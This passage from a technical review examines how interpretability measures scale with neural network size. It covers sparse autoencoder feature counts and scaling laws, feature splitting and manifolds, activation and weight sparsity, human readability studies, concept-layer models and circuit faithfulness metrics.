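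The training method also changes the count, even when the network and dictionary size stay the same. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five methods on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 3,072 latents. Depending on the method, 83% to 100% of the latents were usable after dead and duplicated ones were excluded. Dictionaries trained by the same method from different random starting points also differed. On one measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, the five methods scored from 0.64 to 0.86.

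Another approach gives common features more weight than rare ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines the number of effective features as

F = e^H

where H is the entropy of the latents' activity, a measure of how evenly it is spread. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. A network could have 1,000 interpretable features and only 50 effective ones. This number is less sensitive to rare latents, but a safety researcher looking for a rarely used dangerous capability would want to count exactly those.

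### How many features a layer could store

Mathematicians can put limits on the number of features a layer could hold, even without knowing how many it does hold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, assume that each feature has its own direction and that a fixed weighted sum of the activations must recover its value to within a small error ε. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. They prove that a layer can store them if its width is proportional to

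k² log m

and that no arrangement can do much better.

This width is enough because the number of directions that overlap by less than ε/k grows exponentially with the width of the layer. When the overlap is this small, k active features interfere with any one reading by less than ε in total.

If the number of features active together (k) stays fixed, doubling a layer's width squares the total number of features it could store (m). For example, if one layer could store 1,000 features, a layer twice as wide could store about a million. This growth is faster than any power law. But if k doubles and m stays the same, the layer has to be about four times as wide. The required width depends much more on how many features are active together than on how many there are in total.

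The limit also depends on how the network reads its features. Shi and colleagues place the two features on a single number line. When both are rare enough, a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover them almost perfectly, while the best purely linear readout explains at most half of the variation in each.

Theoretical capacity is a poor estimate of how many features a network actually holds. These results describe the best possible arrangement of features, which training may not find, and they do not show how many features a network would benefit from learning.

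### What autoencoder scaling laws measure

The best-known scaling laws for sparse autoencoders describe how accurately a dictionary rebuilds a network's activations. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of increasingly large models with GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. They varied the total number of latents, n, and the number allowed to be active at once, k. For GPT-4, the error after full training followed

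L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where L is the error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. For a fixed k, the first part is a power law in n with an exponent of −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k). The second part doesn't contain n, so it is a floor that a larger dictionary can't remove. The formula gives these values:

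| Active latents (k) | Fall in reducible error, as a power of n | Increase in n that halves the reducible error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 71-fold | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 37-fold | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 23-fold | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, increasing the dictionary from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.30. No dictionary size would bring it below 0.20. This limit may come from structure in the activations that sparse latents can't represent, or from noise.

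Gao and colleagues also fitted a power law to the error achievable with a given amount of computation, and again the fit was much better with an irreducible term. They considered this law less meaningful because the purpose of training is to obtain good latents, which a low error doesn't guarantee. In the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly with only that latent active, but the latents would reveal nothing about the network's structure.

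The formula doesn't include the number of features in GPT-4, because the researchers choose n. If GPT-4 had a definite number of equally common features, the error should fall until n reached that number and then level off abruptly. The smooth curve fits better with a long tail of increasingly rare features, or with latents that keep dividing the same features more finely.

The largest dictionary also missed a substantial part of what GPT-4 computes. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the version rebuilt from the dictionary's 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

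O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar exponents in a different kind of data. They used text embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts, with each abstract represented as one list of numbers. The error fell as n to the power of −0.12 to −0.18, and faster when more latents could be active.

The similarity to GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor, which tends to give a lower exponent than fitting the same data with a floor. Their dictionaries were two to nine times the width of the embedding, so n varied less than fivefold. As with the artificial mammals in the metabolic debate, a straight line can fit well over a limited range even if the true relationship is curved.

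Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling laws to 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent for dictionary size differed even between layers of the same model, and the geometry of the activations predicted these differences better than depth did.

To separate the causes, Zaher and colleagues trained autoencoders on 150 artificial datasets. The number of dimensions along which the data varied determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature of the data determined how much error remained with the largest dictionaries. The evidence from the Gemma models is weaker because most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, which is enough to calculate a slope but not to show that the relationship is a power law.

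The exponent may also depend on the training data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models dictionary width together with the diversity of the training activations. Anyone comparing a small network with a large one would therefore have to match the layers and the data as well as the dictionary sizes.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues found a more direct link between a dictionary's size and the concepts it contains. They checked which of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) had their own latent in each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Common concepts usually had one, and rare concepts usually didn't.

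A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million latents in use, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of latents in use, the three dictionaries' results fell on nearly the same curve, much as drug concentrations in different species can coincide when plotted in equivalent time. If the rule continues to hold, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion latents in use.

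This rule concerns the required size of a dictionary, not of a network. Two networks of very different sizes process text with much the same concept frequencies, so dictionaries of equal size might recover similar numbers of concepts from both. Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether the relevant frequency was that in the network's training data or in the autoencoder's, because the two datasets were very similar.

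Their results show that the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. But a missing latent doesn't prove that the dictionary has lost the information. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state could together identify New York City. Counting one feature for every concept would therefore overestimate the number of directions the network needs.

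### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries have more latents partly because they contain new concepts and partly because they divide old ones more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a single latent for San Francisco. The next dictionary had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The same part of the larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the smallest.

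Absorption is a related problem, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a", so a complete description needs two active latents. Training favors fewer active latents, so the autoencoder can learn to include the "a" direction in the "ab" latent. The "a" latent then stays inactive for those words, although the network still represents their first letter.

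Peng, Kleinberg and Garg observed this in dictionaries for one of Google's embedding models (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent for "a" responded to 96% of the inputs starting with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the best latent for "a" responded to only 24% of them, while a separate latent for "ab" responded to 87%.

Autoencoders can also learn a separate latent for a combination of two features when neither feature implies the other. Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs. If each feature has one latent, an average of 0.20 latents are active per input. If there are instead three latents, one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, the average is 0.19. A penalty on active latents can therefore favour the set of three, and a researcher would then count three features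 instead of two.

Many researchers concluded from such results that there is no stable set of features for dictionaries to find. Peng and colleagues argue that networks have a fixed set, which they call atomic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, and that general features lost to splitting will eventually return.

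They tested this on two embedding models, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. General features such as "starts with a" often became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier in the largest dictionaries. This pattern disappeared when smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, so splitting may be mostly a result of allowing too few active latents.

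This is good evidence that many latents are more than accidents of dictionary size, but weaker evidence that the total number of features is fixed. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Even with that threshold, about 30% of the directions had no lasting match. The result also may not carry over to models that write text, because embedding models are built for a different task.

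The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power of −1.5, the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary of m latents recovers a number of common features proportional to m^(1/3). Simulated dictionaries recovered many more, so the true relationship may be much steeper, but nobody has proved what it is.

Human inspection doesn't establish which latents are real either. In experiments that Shi and colleagues describe, autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A latent can therefore pass an interpretability test without being a feature the network uses.

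### Curved features

The usual method of counting assumes that each feature is a single direction, but some features need several dimensions. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold.

An autoencoder can approximate a circle with a few latents that each cover a wide arc, or with dozens that each cover a narrow one. Adding latents lowers the error slightly. Someone inspecting the dictionary might mistake each latent for a separate feature, although together they describe a single feature.

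In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this would distort the count. They treat training as dividing N latents among features to minimize the total error. If all features are simple on-or-off directions, each needs exactly one latent. The best dictionary then contains the N most common features, and the count is accurate.

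Now suppose that every feature is a manifold, and that giving it n latents reduces its error to n^(−β). Suppose also that the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so that a larger α means a faster decline from common features to rare ones. The total error is smallest when each feature gets a number of latents proportional to

frequency^(1/(1+β))

Common features get the most. The number of features that get at least one latent depends on which exponent is larger:

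| Condition | Features found | Error falls as |
|---|---|---|
| α smaller than β | proportional to N | N^(−α) |
| β smaller than α | proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) | N^(−β) |

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where one very common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so counting latents would have overestimated the number of features found by a factor of more than 30.

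In this model, the error falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β, so the scaling law for error wouldn't reveal the problem. An observed exponent of 0.16 could mean that new latents capture rarer features, or that they cover already captured ones more finely.

Whether real dictionaries waste latents this way depends on α and β, which are both unknown. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from public Gemma 2 dictionaries, in which activation frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74. But by their definition that exponent equals 1 + α, which would make α negative. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured steeper declines in their own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 and an even faster fall among the rarest latents. If latents corresponded to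 features, α would be between 0 and 0.2 over most of the range.

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With an α of 0.2, a dictionary ten times larger would find 7.5 times as many features, a much smaller distortion than in their simulation. But these estimates are partly circular, because splitting, absorption and tiling change how often latents are active.

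The strongest evidence against severe tiling comes from more realistic shapes. Features usually vary in strength as well as in kind, so their points fill a region instead of lying on a thin shell. When Michaud and colleagues added this variation, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. A circle in two dimensions would then use about four latents, however large the dictionary.

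Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Tiling should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a very close neighbour, but in the one they examined further, those neighbours were all dead, so they were not tiling anything. Tiling is therefore probably not the main reason that large dictionaries contain so many latents, although the researchers left the question open.

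### Can equally good networks have the same features?

A scaling law for features also needs a definition of network size, and a 2024 argument shows how much the choice matters. According to this argument, two popular ideas can't both be true: that superposition within layers fully explains how networks store features, and that networks trained on the same data to the same performance learn identical features.

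The argument starts from a finding in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's shape has little effect on its loss if its parameter count stays about the same. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Suppose, for illustration, that both learned the same 10 million features and stored each one in a single layer:

| | Deep model | Wide model |
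|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 6 |
| Width of each layer | 1,600 | 4,288 |
| Parameters, approximately | 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Width × layers | 76,800 | 25,728 |
| Features per layer | 208,000 | 1.7 million |
| Features per unit of width | 130 | 389 |

The wide model would have to pack features three times as densely as the other model. Denser packing causes more interference unless the features are active less often. But how often a feature is active depends on the text, which is the same for both models. So either the two models' features differ, or superposition within layers is only part of the explanation.

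If each feature is active on one input in 10,000, about 21 features are active at once in each layer of the deep model and about 167, or eight times as many, in each layer of the wide one. The wide model's layers are only 2.7 times as wide as the deep model's. By the bounds from Garg and colleagues, they would need to be more than 60 times as wide for linear reading, and about eight times as wide even with the best nonlinear reading.

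This is a contradiction only if the deep model is already close to the limit. If the deep model's layers have plenty of spare capacity, the wide model can pack features more densely without reaching the limit. There is little evidence about how close trained language models come to it.

The assumption that each feature occupies one layer is also doubtful. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. A feature computed in layer 3 may still be present in layer 30. If every layer carried all 10 million features, the deep model would pack them more densely, because its layers are narrower.

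Two networks can reach nearly the same loss without having identical features. Current methods can't test whether features are strictly identical, because two dictionaries trained on the same network differ if they start from different random points. They also differ if they are trained on different text. When Peng and colleagues changed the training text for the same embedding models, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data.

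The argument therefore rules out the strictest combination of the two ideas, in which networks have identical features, store each one in a single layer and pack them close to the limit. It doesn't rule out networks that share most of their common features and differ in the rare ones.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

Only a few results directly address how feature counts change with network size. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Adding latents also helped less in the larger models. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4 has, so outside researchers can't use this finding to calculate an exponent relating dictionary size to parameter count.

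The result could mean that larger models represent more features. It could also arise if both models had the same total number of features but the larger one had more of them active at once. Describing its activations with only 32 latents would then leave out more, and a bigger dictionary could partly compensate by using latents that stand for combinations of features.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raises the number of active latents in proportion to the width of the network. It reports that the feature count grows with model size across Llama and Qwen language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the dictionaries were almost full, with distinct directions filling over 97% of the 32,768 latents in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 99.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These counts are better read as lower limits, since a larger dictionary might have yielded many more features.

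To estimate a network's total number of features from its latents, researchers would need to enlarge the dictionary until the number of distinct latents in use stopped rising, without running short of training data. They would need to repeat this for a series of networks trained on the same text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the number in use was still rising when the dictionary reached 34 million latents.

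## Sparsity and the readability of single units

Interference depends heavily on how many features are active together, so sparsity is a natural candidate for a size law. Some forms of sparsity are also easier to measure than feature count, because researchers can record which neurons respond to a piece of text. But the term covers several quantities, and these can change in opposite directions as networks grow.

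### Three kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive on an input, averaged over many inputs. If 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are active on a typical token, its activation sparsity is 90%.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually report the number of latents active per token instead. A lower number means a sparser description.

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. Weights are the parameters that connect one unit to another, so a zero weight amounts to a missing connection. Because weights stay fixed after training, this share is the same for every input. In an ordinary network it is close to 0%.

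In this invented example, a larger network is sparser by one measure and less sparse by another:

| | Small network | Large network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer | 1,000 | 4,000 | |
| Neurons active per token | 100 | 200 | |
| Activation sparsity | 90% | 95% | Sparser |
| Latents active per token | 30 | 60 | Less sparse |
| Weight sparsity | 0% | 0% | None |

The large network has twice as many active neurons, but its activation sparsity is higher because it has four times as many neurons in total. The 95% sparsity is relevant to saving computing time by skipping inactive neurons, but the doubling in active latents matters more for interference.

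The number of active latents is hard to compare across network sizes because researchers usually set it themselves. To learn how it scales, they would have to fix a standard of accuracy and find how many active latents each network needs to meet it. Researchers have studied activation sparsity and weight sparsity more directly.

### How many neurons are active on each token

Some networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero, so many of their neurons output exactly zero. Most current language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU, that rarely give exact zeros, so researchers have to decide how small a neuron's contribution must be to count as inactive.

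Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, based the decision on the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In each layer, they left out the neurons with the smallest contributions until the layer's output had changed by a set percentage. They then raised that percentage until perplexity was 1% higher than normal. The activation ratio is the share of neurons still in use at that point.

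They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and tracked how the activation ratio A changed with the number of training tokens D. The curves that fitted best were

ReLU: A = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

SiLU: A = A₀ − c/D^α

where b, c and α are constants fitted separately for each model, with c and α positive. A₀ is the ratio that the model would approach with unlimited data. More training makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse.

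Model size had little effect on the limit A₀. Increasing the parameter count from 0.1 to 1.2 billion raised it by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and lowered it by 2.7 with SiLU. As a check, Luo and colleagues trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on nearly 800 billion tokens. Its limit was 6.5%, close to those of the smaller models. If the share of active neurons is constant, their number scales isometrically with the total, so a network with ten times as many neurons has ten times as many active.

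This result depends on comparing the limits that models approach with training. Small models approach their limits sooner, so models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text could show a size trend that would shrink with further training. The activation ratio also depends on a network's shape. In ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, it rose with the ratio of width to depth until that ratio reached about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. The models in the size comparison all had similar shapes, but shape often changes with size in commercial model families.

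Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, studied such families after training. They set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the highest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy on nine standard tests. They called this share the critical sparsity. The table shows their results for the neurons' final outputs. The exponents come from fitting a log-log line to the share of activations that each model still needed:

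| Model family | Parameters | Critical sparsity, from smallest model to largest | Exponent of the share still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 to 27 billion | 50%, 59%, 69%, 74% | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 to 8 billion | 44%, 50%, 52% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 32 billion | 47%, 50%, 71%, 61%, 72%, 66% | −0.13 |

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, but the families differ too much for one exponent to fit them all. Over a 1,000-fold increase in size, an exponent of −0.20 would cut the share needed about fourfold, while −0.07 would cut it only 1.6-fold. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated more zeros than the 32-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that uneven changes in width and depth may explain some of these fluctuations.

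Training changes the exponent too. The Gemma figures above are for models trained only to predict text. In the versions further trained to follow instructions, which have the same numbers of parameters and layers, critical sparsity rises from 50% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest, and the exponent is about −0.36.

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the share of neurons needed at critical sparsity falls by almost half, but the number needed per layer rises by about 60%. The smallest model needs about 3,400 of the 6,912 neurons in each layer, and the largest needs about 5,600 of 21,504.

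These findings are partly consistent with the nearly flat limits in *Sparsing Law*. Gemma, Llama and Qwen all use smooth activation functions, and *Sparsing Law* also found that larger models using SiLU, one such function, were slightly sparser. The tests may explain some of the remaining difference, because larger models do better on the same tests, and models tended to tolerate more zeros on tests they did well on.

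### How many neurons it takes to detect a feature

Counting active neurons doesn't show what any of them represent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examines how few neurons a probe needs to detect a given feature. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a network's activations whether a text has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works nearly as well as one with k = 256, one neuron carries most of the information the probe needs.

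They tested more than 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the pattern varied by type:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as models grew.
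- Parts of speech and compound words changed little.
- For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two opposing processes to explain this. Larger models learn rarer features and can give some of them their own neurons, which makes those features easier to find. Larger models may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and online comments capitalized for emphasis. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the large model, even though each may be easier to describe.

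An average exponent for all features would hide this. It would also depend on which features the researchers chose, since a list with more facts and fewer parts of speech would show a stronger trend towards sparsity.

A neuron that is easy to identify may matter less in a large model. Fixing a French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The effect shrank 40-fold while the total number of neurons grew about 43-fold, from roughly 12,000 to 524,000. With only two data points, the close match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the larger model had many other ways to handle French. A correct description of that one neuron would explain very little of the larger model's behaviour on French text.

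All seven models came from one family trained on the same data. A successful probe shows only that the neurons contain information, which the network might not use.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Ordinary training leaves nearly every weight nonzero, so each neuron connects to a great many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with most of those connections removed. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

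The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how easy they were to interpret, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could perform it to a fixed standard while all other units were held at their average values. They measured the circuit's size by counting the connections within it. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One circuit for closing strings had 12 units and nine connections, and the researchers could describe what every part did.

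Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that increasing weight sparsity at a fixed width made circuits smaller but predictions worse. When they kept the number of nonzero weights constant and widened the network, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank.

This is possible because widening a layer without adding nonzero weights leaves fewer connections per output and gives training more places to put them, so it can find better arrangements. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10,000 nonzero weights uses 1% of its possible connections, an average of ten per output. With 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the same 10,000 weights are only 0.25% of the possible connections, an average of five per output.

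This is good evidence that a wider network can be easier to interpret when the number of working connections stays the same. Making an ordinary network larger also adds working connections. The researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is small for a language model. Longer training improved the models' predictions but also tended to make circuits bigger.

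The main obstacle to using this method on the most capable models is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Their designers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, but hope that small sparse models share mechanisms with large ordinary ones. One experiment gives this some support. A sparse model estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The experiment does not show whether much larger models would make the same mistakes.

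Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. It compares sparse training with ordinary training, so it doesn't provide an exponent for size.

### Testing whether people can read a unit

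Small circuits and sparse activations are only indirect signs that a network is easy to understand. A more direct test is to ask people to predict what a unit will respond to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports such a test of 767 units in nine image-recognition networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

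Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then looked at two new images and chose the one they expected to activate the unit more. Random guessing would score 50%. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images generated to raise or lower the unit's activation.

People scored about 80% with real photographs for all nine networks, with only small differences between them. None of the networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the smallest in the study and a design almost a decade old, and some of the newest did slightly worse. With synthetic images, scores were lower overall and tended to be lowest for networks that were better at recognizing objects. There had been reason to expect larger networks to be easier to read, because a network with more units might need less superposition, and each unit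 would then respond to fewer unrelated things.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. In the main test, one of the two new images was among the strongest activators in a large collection, and the other was among the weakest. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, scores dropped sharply. A person may recognize an image that strongly activates a unit without being able to predict how the unit responds to ordinary images.

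The study is better evidence against a large benefit from size than for an exponent of zero. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, only a 13-fold difference, and their designs varied along with their size. A pharmacologist who compared nine unrelated species over such a narrow range of weights would also struggle to separate the effect of size from other differences between them. The study also compared training sets over a much wider range, from about 1 million to 400 million images, and more data showed no benefit either.

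### A language model with a built-in concept layer

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, reports the opposite trend in language models that the company designed to be interpretable. It states that larger versions separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly and detect them more reliably.

The design adds a concept layer just before the model's output. Guide Labs first labelled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The layer then has to rebuild the model's internal state as a sum of three parts:

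state = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The discovered concepts are extra directions that the model learns without human labels. The output is a weighted sum of the state, so each concept's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly.

Guide Labs measured four properties and fitted each one to the amount of training computation C with

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

where e is the value that the property approaches at very large scale. The sign is plus for properties that should fall and minus for those that should rise. All four improved with computation, both in conventional models that predict one token at a time and in diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. The company then used its small diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters:

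| Property | Better if | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share of each prediction that comes from concepts | Higher | 92% | 88% |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

This is close to what an allometric law for network internals would look like. The extrapolation was long, since Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest small model, according to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report behind the post. The company describes its results as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the small models span a factor of about 30, and most of the range is the gap between them and Steerling-8B.

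The exponents are much less certain than the predictions suggest. For errors in detecting concepts, β was 0.385 in the conventional models and 0.054 in the diffusion models, a sevenfold difference. There was too little data to determine both the exponent and the final value e, so different combinations could fit almost equally well. Even the match in the first row is looser than it looks, because the technical report puts the error within 0.0004, which could be as much as a fifth of the measured value.

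Guide Labs also fitted parameters P and training tokens D separately:

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P × P^(−α) + A_D × D^(−β))

This raised the share of variation explained from 49–75% to 62–94%, though some improvement was likely because the new formula has five adjustable constants instead of three. Detecting concepts and keeping them separate depended mostly on the number of parameters, while the match between concepts and their labels depended mostly on the amount of training data. A law based only on total computation would not capture this difference, just as a law based only on weight cannot distinguish a premature baby from an older, undernourished one of the same weight.

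There are several reasons for caution about the four measures. Guide Labs is reporting on its own architecture, and it chose the measures to test whether that architecture works as intended. Training directly reduces the first two and increases the third, so it is not surprising that a model with more computation does better on them. The share of a prediction that comes from concepts also includes discovered concepts, which have no human label and may be hard to understand. The fourth measure, the match between concepts and their labels, was not a direct goal of training, but a language model judged it, not a person.

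The concept library also stayed the same size as the models grew. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the model when the main network has 10 million parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. Small models may do badly partly because 33,000 concepts have to fit into a narrow layer. If the library grew along with the model, the improvement with size could be smaller.

### Separating the design from the size

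Guide Labs measured how well a trained layer did its job, while the vision study measured what people could predict about ordinary units, so their results don't contradict each other. Guide Labs attributes the favourable trend to its training method and expects ordinary models to get harder to interpret as they grow. If that is right, the trend comes from the design, just as the missing liver enzyme is a trait of the cat family and not of animals of a particular weight.

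The comparison of activation functions is cleaner evidence for the same point. Luo and colleagues trained ReLU and SiLU models of the same sizes on the same data, and more training made the ReLU models sparser and the SiLU models less sparse. A researcher who had studied only small ReLU models would have wrongly predicted that SiLU models would also become sparser.

A similar experiment could test readability. Guide Labs trained matching series of models with and without the concept layer, but its four measures can't be applied to the models without it. People could instead try to predict the responses of units from both series, as they did in the vision study. The results would show whether larger models are easier to read and whether the concept layer is the reason.

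## Circuit size: how many components a task uses

The number of active neurons includes those used for anything a network does with a piece of text. Explaining a single behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, requires knowing how many components contribute to it.

Circuit size is the number of nodes or edges that researchers must keep to reproduce a stated share of the network's performance on a task. A node is a component, usually an attention head or a layer's block of neurons. An edge is a connection that carries one node's output to a later node. Circuit size depends on which unit researchers count, what share of performance they require, and what they do with the parts they leave out.

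### Two faithfulness levels, two answers

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, defines the faithfulness of a circuit with k edges as

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(full) − Y(corrupted))

where Y is the score on the task. In the Mary-and-John task, Y is the gap between the network's scores for "Mary" and "John", and Y(corrupted) is the gap when the prompt has the names swapped. Suppose the full network's gap is 4 and the corrupted gap is −4. A circuit with a gap of 2.4 then has a faithfulness of 6.4/8, or 80%.

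In the following example, both networks and all the figures are invented. Network B has ten times as many parameters as network A.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, network A | Faithfulness, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 200 | 82% | 65% |
| 400 | 86% | 83% |
| 800 | 89% | 96% |
| 1,600 | 96% | 99% |

At a threshold of 80%, network A needs 200 edges and network B needs 400, so circuit size appears to grow with parameter count (exponent 0.30). At 95%, A needs 1,600 and B needs 800, so circuit size appears to shrink as parameter count grows (exponent −0.30).

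Elimadi measured a similar reversal in two versions of GPT-2 small. One received extra training on ordinary text. The other received adversarial training on the same text, in which small disturbances to the input try to mislead the model. Both versions solved the Mary-and-John task more than 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges each one needed:

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
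|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% and 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain edge counts, so the ties may hide small differences. The eightfold gap at 95% is too large for this to explain. The two networks have exactly the same number of parameters. Elimadi considers a subset with less than 85% faithfulness too incomplete to call a circuit, but many other researchers accept 80%.

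### What to count and how to remove the rest

Researchers test a circuit by ablating, or disabling, everything outside it. They can set the outputs of the other parts to zero, hold them at their average values or replace them with the values they would have on a corrupted prompt. Suppose later layers rely on a head that always outputs the same number. Setting its output to zero would damage the network, so the circuit would have to include the head, but replacing the output with its value from another prompt would change nothing, so the circuit could leave the head out.

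*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation method, including the replacement value, the type of component and the word positions affected. It compares published circuit studies and finds that no two of their methods match on all six choices.

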